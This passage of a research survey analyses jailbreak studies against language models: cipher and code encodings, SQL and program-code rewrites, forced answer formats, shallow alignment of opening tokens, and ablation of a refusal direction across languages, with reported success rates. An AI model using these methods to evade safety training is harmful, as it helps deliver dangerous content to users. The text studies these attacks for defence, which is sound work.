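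When the same researchers applied one code on top of another, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose to 78%. Overload could explain the increase, but so could mismatched generalization, because a second code also takes the text further from the safety data. The Gemini exception in the bijection study fits neither hypothesis well. A code close to plaintext is easy to translate and close to what safety training covers, so refusals should return under both hypotheses. If they do not, the prompt that teaches the code may be the cause.

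Huang and colleagues did not report how often the models refuse harmless requests in the code without a filter, which makes the refusals in codes close to plaintext hard to interpret. They sent 100 harmless requests through the filtered system, but that test measured the filters. The filter based on Claude 3 Haiku blocked 96% of the requests, the one based on GPT-4o-mini blocked 12%, and the one based on Sonnet blocked none.

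Some of those refusals may be a reaction to the long prompt about a secret language. In the template control by Zhang and colleagues, merely announcing an encoding made Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmless requests. They also cite a result from Handa and colleagues in which the over-refusal rate in invented codes reached 40% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model. If many of the refusals near plaintext are reactions to the prompt, the fall in refusals at middling dispersion may partly reflect a weaker reaction to the prompt and not a failure to judge harm. The exam results make a blanket refusal of coded text unlikely, but the exam prompts also contained examples of coded questions with answers.

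Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) later repeated the experiment in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, using three small open models, 100 harmful requests, six levels of dispersion and six numbers of teaching examples. The lowest level provides a useful control because no letters change, so the request is in plain English inside a prompt that teaches a code. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the numbers of teaching examples.

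| Model | No letters changed | 8 letters changed | 13 or more changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49–81% | 12–23% | 0–28% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33–52% | 2–4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1–17% | 4–8% | 0% |

All three models had their highest rate when the request was not encoded. The paper's headline figure for this attack, 81% on Mistral, therefore comes from plaintext requests, although Maple, Kumar and Tapwal treat that condition as one more variant of the attack. The results do not show that the teaching prompt caused these answers, because the study has no condition without it, and Mistral often failed to refuse ordinary plaintext requests when Zhang and colleagues tested it.

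The results also provide little evidence about whether harmful answers peak at intermediate dispersion in more capable models, since these three models could hardly use the codes. Mistral still gave some answers that the judge counted as harmful when half the alphabet or more had changed, but almost only when the prompt contained the fewest examples. This suggests that Mistral did not produce those answers by reading the code.

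### Newer models and reasoning

The closest replication on recent commercial models is *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, from September 2026. It taught letter codes to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in some cases a few letters at a time, until they could answer harmless questions in the code. The models refused harmful requests when the code changed only a few letters. Refusals weakened once the code passed a certain level of difficulty, which differed between models. This matches the first part of the pattern that Huang and colleagues found in 2024.

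The newer models failed to different extents. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic was already retiring, freely answered harmful requests in the code. GPT-5.5 did so only when the coded text also contained a known jailbreak prompt. Two older models, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, produced only gibberish. The paper takes this as a sign that the newer models' ability to use the code has created a new weakness. But Huang and colleagues had already taught codes to models from 2024 with more elaborate prompts, so the boundary between generations is not that clear.

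These results are all for models with reasoning switched off, though many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. With reasoning on, the models translated the request and planned the answer in English, and the codes no longer overcame their safety training. The overload hypothesis can explain this, because the model decodes the request before judging it. Mismatched generalization can also explain it, because the reasoning restates the request in wording that safety training covers.

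The same ambiguity affects a test with images. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) found that models that accept images give more harmful answers when text in the image is blurred, distorted or partly hidden. It proposes that the effort of reading suppresses the judgement of harm, and reports that separating transcription from the safety check restores safe behaviour. That result is expected if overload is the cause, but the transcription also gives the model a clean English version of the request. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting a model reason at length in the code without writing the plaintext.

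Reasoning does not always make a model safer. *Three Minds, One Legend* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on requests encoded with one to six combined ciphers. As the number of ciphers grew, the model recovered less of the original request, and harmful answers rose, peaked and then fell, whether reasoning was on or off. With reasoning on, the peak was higher and came at a harder combination. Reasoning evidently helped the model use harder codes but did not make it refuse more reliably in them. The study is only an indirect test of prompt-defined codes, because it mostly used known ciphers and its prompts also included a fictional story. *MetaCipher* (2025) found better results with reasoning. Across 12 models and 21 ciphers, all but one of the reasoning models gave harmful answers much less often than the other models, though none resisted every attack.

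Codes also impair models less than they used to. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models biology and science questions through 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with the maximum amount of reasoning lost 7.7%. The steady loss of exam accuracy that Huang and colleagues measured in 2024 therefore depends partly on the model.

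Zhu and colleagues also looked at why weaker models lose more accuracy. In the three models they examined, accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with whether the model had decoded the question. Much of the loss in weak models seems to come from failing to decode the question, rather than from a shortage of capacity after decoding it. The stronger models lost more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact, which is expected if decoding and reasoning compete for capacity. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions.

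Their study measured accuracy, not refusal, but its results suggest a way to test the overload hypothesis. If refusals fail because decoding uses up capacity, a model like Opus 4.6, which loses little accuracy in most codes, should refuse in a new code almost as reliably as in plaintext. If refusals fail because safety training never covered such text, the model should still refuse less reliably in the code, even with capacity to spare. Measurements of the harm gap in prompt-defined codes are hard to find for models this strong, so neither prediction has been properly tested.

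## Query languages, program code and invented syntaxes

A cipher changes the letters of a request. A formal syntax, such as a database query or a piece of program code, can leave the words readable and change the sentence around them. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the fern question could become

`SELECT watering_method FROM plant_care WHERE plant = 'fern'`

The SQL query keeps the words "watering" and "fern", so a model that knows SQL has little to decode. But it drops "how do I", so it no longer has the sentence form that the original question shared with many safety training examples. There is no real database, and the prompt asks the model to write the rows that the query would return.

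Formal syntaxes can separate two surface cues, sensitive words and familiar sentence forms. A model that refuses harmful requests because of their sentence form should comply when the request is written as a query, while a model that refuses because of sensitive words or because it recognises the harm should still refuse.

Some evidence suggests that models use sentence form as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Olmo 2 models on simple facts, giving each subject area its own grammatical pattern. The models completed over 90% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40% to 51% in a pattern from another subject. They also kept giving the expected answer when the question no longer made sense, as in "Where is Paris undefined?"

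Shaib and colleagues then sent 1,000 harmful requests to Olmo 2 7B, which refused 40% of them. When the researchers added phrases with grammar typical of other training tasks, refusal ranged from 2.5% to 55% with phrases modelled on reasoning tasks, and from 19% to 79% with phrases modelled on mathematics. Sentence form may well affect refusal, but it doesn't always weaken it, and the added phrases also changed the prompts' content.

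### Known formats and invented ones

*StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on 159 harmful requests. A separate model rewrote each request up to ten times in a given format, and a request counted as a success if any version drew a harmful answer. Two of the formats, SQL and Cypher, are query languages. Four others, JSON, XML, YAML and Protocol Buffers, store and exchange data, and the model has to fill in a structure. The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each invent a syntax, Sylph and Symlogix, which the prompt defined. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet follow.

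| Format | Requests with at least one harmful answer | Refusal rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext, one attempt | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| SQL | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Cypher | 82.4% | 20.0% |
| Protocol Buffers | 27.7% | 57.2% |
| JSON | 17.0% | 81.0% |
| XML | 14.5% | 80.8% |
| YAML | 12.6% | 56.7% |
| Symlogix (invented) | 23.3% | 72.0% |
| Sylph (invented) | 9.4% | 83.8% |

Claude refused far more often in the invented syntaxes than in SQL, which must have appeared many times in its pretraining data, so refusal does not simply weaken as text becomes less familiar. The type of task seems to matter more, since both query languages had high rates of harmful answers and all four data formats had low ones.

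It is less clear that Claude refused because it recognised harm. Defining a new syntax takes at least several hundred tokens, and Claude may have reacted to the long, unusual prompt. Yoosuf and colleagues sent no harmless requests in these syntaxes, so the harm gap can't be calculated. By contrast, Llama 3.2 90B refused under 9% of prompts in either invented syntax and gave harmful answers to 71% of requests in Sylph and 86% in Symlogix (the paper's text gives 80.5% for Symlogix).

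The study's main claim about generalization comes from comparing JSON with SQL.

| Model | Harmful answers, JSON | Harmful answers, SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.7% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0% | 88.7% |

Yoosuf and colleagues point out that JSON already appeared in published collections of attacks, so developers had probably included it in safety training. They conclude that this training did not carry over to SQL. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers could not see the training data of GPT-4o or Claude. The tasks also differed, since the JSON prompts ask a model to fill in a structure and the SQL prompts ask it to answer a query. A more direct test would be to train a model to refuse requests in JSON and then measure how often it refuses requests in SQL.

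### Refusing and failing to understand

One column of the Claude table counts requests and the other counts individual prompts, so the table does not show how often a single prompt succeeded, though this can be estimated for SQL. Claude gave a harmful answer to 141 requests, after 2.8 attempts on average. If the other 18 requests used all ten attempts, there were about 575 prompts in total. Roughly 25% of them received a harmful answer, 8% received a refusal, and about two-thirds received neither. In those remaining cases, Claude may have misread the prompt or answered too vaguely for the judge to count the answer as harmful.

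The same calculation for YAML leaves about 42% of prompts with neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, so refusals only partly explain Claude's low rate of harmful answers there. With SQL, Llama 3.2 90B sometimes only repeated a dash, which Yoosuf and colleagues attribute to a lack of ability.

Misreading does not explain Claude's results in the invented syntaxes, however. Claude must have been able to use both, because its rate of harmful answers rose to 48% in Sylph and 62% in Symlogix when the researchers added further disguises that should have made the prompts harder to read. Under the same change, Llama's rate in Sylph fell from 71% to 38% while its refusals rose only to 17%, so the added disguises had probably made the prompts too hard for it.

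### QueryAttack and translating before answering

In *Making Them a Malicious Database*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test, called QueryAttack, on 13 models. They reduced each request to a few key terms and wrote them as a short query in the style of one of nine languages, including SQL, Python and Java. The prompt explained how to read the query and asked for an answer in ordinary English. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 82% of requests in a single style and to 94% in at least one style. Five Llama models refused between 2% and 4% of requests.

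Llama 3.1 70B refused more often when the query looked like SQL or a web address than when it looked like other code. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is because these two styles are closer to natural language. The result seems to conflict with *StructTransform*, where SQL had the lowest refusal rate of any format in the Claude table, but the two studies used different models and built their queries differently. Results for SQL therefore depend a good deal on how the researcher writes the query.

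Zou and colleagues also tested a defence in which the model picks out the parts of the query, then restates it in ordinary language before answering. They used 50 requests in three styles.

| Model | Harmful answers without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 92% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 76% |

(The paper gives Gemini's drop as 74 points, which does not match its other figures.)

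The large drops in three models suggest that these models had understood the queries and refused once the request was restated in ordinary sentences. This supports the idea that refusal depends partly on sentence form, since the queries already contained many of the key words. But the defence also made the models spend more time on what the user wanted, which might have helped even without the English sentence. It is unclear why GPT-3.5 barely changed. Zou and colleagues did not test the defence on harmless queries, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal.

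### Whether coding ability has outgrown safety training

Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) argue more broadly in *CodeMimicry* that models have become very good at writing programs while their safety training has remained mostly in natural language. They call the result a "safety generalization lag", which is mismatched generalization applied to code. In their test, a second model hid each request in an unfinished program and had up to five attempts, using the target's reply to revise the program after each failure. On average across eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, 96% of requests eventually drew a harmful answer.

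Much of that effect came from text that was not code. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 90% with the full prompt but 36% when the researchers sent the program without the accompanying instructions. Filtering out comments, the ordinary-language notes that programmers leave in code, also reduced success substantially.

The word "lag" also implies a gap that grows as models get better at coding, which the study did not measure. The rates for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the chat version of GPT-5 were 90%, 100% and 96%, too close to the maximum to show a trend.

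Liang and colleagues also compared activations in Llama 3 8B. The model's activations on harmful programs it completed were more like those on harmless programs than those on harmful programs it refused. The model may have missed the harm in the programs it completed, but the difference could equally reflect refusal itself, because the researchers had sorted the harmful programs by whether the model refused them.

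### Answer formats that leave no place for a refusal

A refusal is usually a sentence or two of ordinary language, but many applications need a single letter, a number or a JSON record that another program can read. If the prompt merely asks for such a format, the model can still refuse by ignoring the instruction. A developer can also enforce the format through constrained decoding. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains, this technique checks every possible next token and sets the probability of any that would break the format to zero. If the model gives token j a probability pⱼ, and mⱼ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

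mⱼpⱼ / (m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … + mₙpₙ)

Suppose the model trained to decline fern questions faces a multiple-choice question about ferns. It gives a 95% probability to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", 2% to the letter A, and 1% each to B, C and D. If the format permits only those four letters, the probability of A rises to 40% and that of each other letter to 20%. The user then sees an ordinary answer, although the model would almost certainly have refused without the restriction.

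An enforced format can still leave room for refusals. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide describes a feature that keeps answers to a developer's JSON format but allows explicit refusals, which software can detect.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested prompts that only ask for a choice. They wrote 300 harmful questions, each with four harmful options, and sent them to 14 models. When asked in English to choose an option and explain why, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 34.3% of the questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 to 96.7% and Llama 3.1 8B to 70.0%. Adding a fifth option, to refuse, cut these rates to 1.3%, 6.7% and 64.7% respectively. Llama chose the refusal option only 2% of the time.

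The lack of a refusal option seems to matter a great deal for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but the fifth option also reminds the model that it can refuse. A general safety instruction, with no fifth option, lowered GPT-4o's rate to the same 1.3%, so the reminder alone may have been enough to cause the drop. The harmful options also contributed, since GPT-4o's rate fell from 31.0% to 8.7% when Chen and colleagues removed them from the Chinese version but still asked for an answer and an explanation.

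### Inside a multiple-choice answer

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, looked for the cause inside two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used 3,668 questions from a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question once with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, and several times without options. Without options, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. With options, both models almost never refused. The models also answered the questions they usually refused about as accurately as the rest, so they had the knowledge to answer both kinds.

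The researchers then used a tuned lens, a small trained converter for each layer that turns the layer's activations into a prediction of the model's next token. It shows roughly where in the network a reply forms. To track refusal in Llama, they followed the word "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and under 2% of its other answers. In Qwen, they followed "As".

| What becomes likely | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
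|---|---|---|
| The correct letter, with options | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| The opening of a refusal, without options | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

The required format seems to have kept refusal from building up, rather than the answer letter overtaking it. The letter emerges within a few layers and a refusal builds up over many, but in multiple-choice prompts the opening of a refusal stayed close to zero in every layer. Llama's activations at layer 11, before the letter appeared, also point to an early effect. The researchers measured how closely these activations aligned with a direction associated with refusal. For questions that Llama usually refused, the alignment was 0.11 to 0.12 without options and under 0.04 with them, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. However, the two readings come from different tokens in the prompt, and the pattern in Qwen was much weaker.

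Answering with a letter also competed directly with refusing, to some extent. Epifantsev and colleagues switched off ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that strongly favoured answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, while the probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 1% to only about 5%. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, refusal did not return.

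The instruction to give only a letter had a larger effect on refusals than the options did. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused, the probability that it would begin a refusal was about 50% when the prompt listed the options without that instruction, and about 5% with it. Chen and colleagues found a large effect from the options, but all of their options were harmful answers, and they asked the model to explain its choice.

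A model that doesn't refuse here has not necessarily failed. A single-letter answer gives a user far less than a written explanation, and a model could reasonably treat an exam question as less dangerous. The layer readings cannot rule this out because they measure refusal, not how harmful the model judges the request to be.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins, which helps to explain why a required format has so much influence. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its replies with a refusal phrase, that fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.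 The model could already continue a refusal before safety training, so the training only had to make it start one.

Qi and colleagues measured this by taking harmful answers and comparing the two versions' predictions at each token. For position k, the difference is

D(k) = Σ P(v) × log[P(v) / Q(v)]

where P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and untrained versions give to token v, after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D(k) was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Training examples offer little practice at recovering from such a start, because people rarely write a reply that begins to comply and then refuses.

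A required format often fixes these opening tokens. A JSON record begins with a bracket, and a one-letter answer ends after its first token. The finding also fits the Base64 results from 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 failed most often if their replies had to be encoded. This link is an inference, since Qi and colleagues studied small models answering in ordinary English. The finding cannot explain the QueryAttack results, because those replies were in English and could have opened with a normal refusal.

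The model's activations may still indicate harm after the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart in the activations as the answer gets longer, if researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. Training can also extend the effect of refusal into more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly the model suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100, and reports a score of 3.3 with a standard training method and 9.0 with a staged one.

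## The refusal direction and how far languages share it

A model that refuses in both English and German could use the same mechanism for both languages or a separate one for each. Counting refusals cannot show which it uses, because the replies would be the same either way. Researchers have therefore studied the activations, and in many open models they have found a single direction that largely controls refusal. If the direction found in English also controls refusal in rare languages, those languages probably share the mechanism, even if the model seldom refuses in them.

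### Finding the direction

The activations at one token and layer are several thousand numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A direction is a way of moving that point, such as adding three to one number for every four added to another.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched for a direction tied to refusal in 13 open chat models of the time, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. For each of these positions and each layer, they computed

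r = μ − ν

where μ is the average activation for the harmful instructions and ν is the average for the harmless ones. This gave one candidate for every combination of position and layer. They tried the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that changed refusal most effectively while changing little else.

They then tested the chosen direction in two ways. To remove it, they replaced each activation x with

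x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and the dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along it. They did this at every layer and token, so that the model could not use the direction anywhere. To add it, they used

x′ = x + r

at every token, but only in the layer that r came from.

Suppose the activations of the model trained to decline questions about ferns had only two numbers, and averaged (4, 5) for fern questions and (1, 1) for cactus questions. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). For a fern question at (5, 5), r̂ · x is 7, and removing the direction gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. Adding r to a cactus question at (1, 2) gives (4, 6), close to the fern average. If the direction controls refusal, the model should now answer the fern question and decline the cactus one.

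The real models behaved much like this. Unmodified, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse much less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most exam scores, so the drop in refusals did not come merely from damage to the models' general abilities.

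Something in Llama-2 7B other than the refusal direction can evidently also keep its answers safe. With the direction removed, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of another set of requests, but to only 22.6% when the developer's default instructions, which include safety guidelines, came first.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect and note that it could stand for "harm" or "danger". Aziz and colleagues compute a direction in almost the same way and call it a harmfulness direction. Since Zhao and colleagues found separate patterns for harmfulness and refusal, the name alone doesn't show which of the two the direction represents.

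### Why intervention is better evidence than correlation

The subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets of instructions. If the harmful ones are longer or more often begin with "write", r will partly reflect length or that word. A direction can therefore separate the two sets perfectly and still have no effect on refusal. Removing the direction tests whether refusal depends on it, and adding it tests whether it is enough to cause refusal.

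In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) give an example where correlation would have misled. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, and computed one direction from harmful and harmless prompts and another from refusals and compliant replies. The direction computed from replies correlated cleanly with refusal, but adding it restored refusal in at most one of five trials. Adding the direction computed from prompts restored refusal for 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests that the model had answered. Five trials is a small sample, but the difference is large.

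A random direction of the same length restored refusal for about 13% of the requests, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model. Adding a vector can also put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce, and removing a direction can remove unrelated information with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both interventions to test whether directions are relevant to refusal, but does not treat the results as proof of causation.

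### The English direction in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended the method to 14 languages. They translated the instructions with Google Translate and tested each language on 572 harmful requests. They then translated the replies back into English for a classifier to judge, and counted any reply that was not a refusal as compliance.

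Removing the refusal direction found in English substantially raised compliance in every language in which the models normally refused requests, across several Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models. Removing a direction found in German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases.

Yoruba was a partial exception. Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of the Yoruba requests, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%. Adding the English direction cut compliance to zero in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba.

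Wang and colleagues also compared the directions themselves, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between languages' refusal directions was consistently high, with a peak around layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan measured about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages.

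Near-parallel directions are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the interventions. The prompts in every language were translations of the same instructions, so any difference in topic between the harmful and harmless sets would appear in every language and make the directions more similar. Languages may also share the mechanism by way of English. When Sarvam-30B received prompts in Indian languages, it wrote most of its reasoning in English letters, and English words related to refusal were already detectable in its middle layers.

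### Poor separation or a weaker signal

If languages share a refusal mechanism, something must explain why models answer harmful requests in some of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured it with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to prompts of the same kind and b is the average distance to prompts of the other kind. An average near 1 means two tight groups far apart, and an average near 0 means that they overlap.

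| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in all three models, but the scores predict refusal poorly among the other languages. By this measure, Llama separates harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless prompts.

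Aziz and colleagues dispute the explanation because their direction from high-resource languages still separated the two kinds of request in low-resource languages, though with lower scores. Both findings can be true, because the silhouette score depends on distances in every dimension. Prompts that vary a lot in unrelated ways will get a low score even if one direction separates the two kinds well.

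The interventions by Aziz and colleagues are consistent with a weaker signal. Removing their refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Adding it restored many but not all refusals in low-resource languages, and Qwen needed a larger amount there than in high-resource languages.

Two directions can be almost parallel and still differ greatly in strength. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) defines a measure that takes account of both. If r_E is the English direction and r_L the one for another language, neither scaled to length 1, the share of the English direction that the other language retains is

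(r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E)

which equals their cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. The English direction in Sarvam-30B has a length of 37.4, and those for the Indian languages have lengths of 22 to 25. With a cosine of 0.90, they retain only about 53% to 60% of the English signal.

A stricter comparison suggests that the signal can also disappear in some languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and length, in 18 languages. Its probes detected harm well in most languages but were close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Aziz and colleagues found a clear signal in Yoruba in two of the same models, but they used less closely matched prompts and measured at one chosen middle layer, so the studies are not directly comparable.

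Ifebi and colleagues conclude that low-resource input leaves the refusal mechanism "intact but untriggered". But they read the activations without changing them, so their study alone cannot show that the mechanism still works.

The degree of sharing also differs between models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the features most associated with safety overlapped in direction with those that mark the prompt's language, especially in the late layers. In Gemma-2-9B, they were largely separate. Switching off safety features could also change the language of the reply, so interventions aimed at refusal may have other effects. The study compared only the top five features of each kind per layer, which could miss some of what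 languages share.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Wang and colleagues tested only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba, so that result could have been an isolated case. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

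Where compliance is already 92%, removing a direction can raise it by at most 8 points. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the largest possible increase:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

A value of 1 means that all remaining refusals disappeared, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that refusals became more common. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99, so

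Δ = (0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.99

The attack success rate also rose, from 0.16 to 0.91, so most of the new replies were not just nonsense that contained no refusal.

The table gives compliance after removing each direction, with Δ in brackets, calculated from less heavily rounded rates.

| Direction taken from | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
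| None removed | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.26) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The English direction removed most of the few refusals that the model still gave in Bashkir and Tajik, so those refusals apparently depended on the same direction as refusals in English. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well on English and Belarusian requests but had little effect in Bashkir.

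The Bashkir and Tajik directions transferred poorly, and removing them did not raise compliance even in their own languages. Compliance in Tajik was unchanged without the Tajik direction, and compliance in Bashkir fell without the Bashkir direction. But removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, so it evidently contains part of what controls refusal. Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any of the languages therefore seems too strong for the Tajik direction.

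Δ is also unstable for Bashkir and Tajik requests. The model initially refused only about 69 of the 572 requests in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik, so a change in five replies shifts Δ by 0.07 for Bashkir and 0.11 for Tajik.

Adding the English direction brought back some refusals. Compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik, compared with a fall from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that English activations also restored refusal in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba in four models. But it also reports that the method can have little effect, or reduce refusal, depending on how the model behaved beforehand.

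These results show that the later layers can still turn the direction into a refusal when the prompt is in Bashkir or Tajik. They don't show that the model had detected the harm, because adding the direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too. Ivanova gives no refusal rates for harmless requests with the direction added, but Kompella and Mahajan do. Their intervention made Sarvam-30B refuse 65% of harmful requests and only 4% of harmless ones. The model must already have processed the harmful requests differently, most likely because it had partly detected the harm.

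### A shared mechanism that the input does not trigger

A plausible explanation for these results is that languages share the later part of the refusal mechanism, while the signal that triggers it depends on how well the model represents the input. Arditi and colleagues observed something similar within English. Adding a certain string of characters after a harmful instruction stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing and reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions. Random strings of the same length left the activity high. With the string that stopped refusal, the attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the string. They tested only one model and one string this way, but the example shows that a prompt can prevent refusal without damaging the mechanism behind it.

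The failure of the Bashkir and Tajik directions fits this account, but it could also come from noise. Each average covers 128 prompts. If one of the numbers in the activations has a standard deviation of σ across prompts, then chance gives the difference between two such averages a standard error of

σ × √(2/128) = σ/8

This error does not shrink when the true difference is small, and it adds up over thousands of dimensions. The true difference may well be small in Tajik and Bashkir, which had silhouette scores of 0.065 and 0.046, compared with 0.356 for English. Wang and colleagues also keep only the harmful training prompts that the model leans towards refusing, and these may be scarce in a language where it rarely refuses. A noisy direction would fail the removal test even if the model used the same mechanism to refuse in Bashkir and English.

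The choice of layer could matter too. At layer 30, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar to it around layers 20 to 25. Both languages may therefore have a related signal at a different layer from the one tested.

Poor translation could produce the same pattern. If a harmful request lost its meaning in Bashkir, the model would have nothing harmful to refuse, and its activations would look more like those for harmless requests. Ivanova used machine translation and had no native knowledge of any of the three target languages, but checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. The checks were weakest for Bashkir. All the findings come from one model.

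The evidence is strongest that the English direction can be used to remove refusals, since this result recurs across several model families. The claim that poorly represented languages lack a usable direction of their own is much less certain, and it rests mostly on the tests most affected by noise and translation.

### The same test on prompt-defined codes

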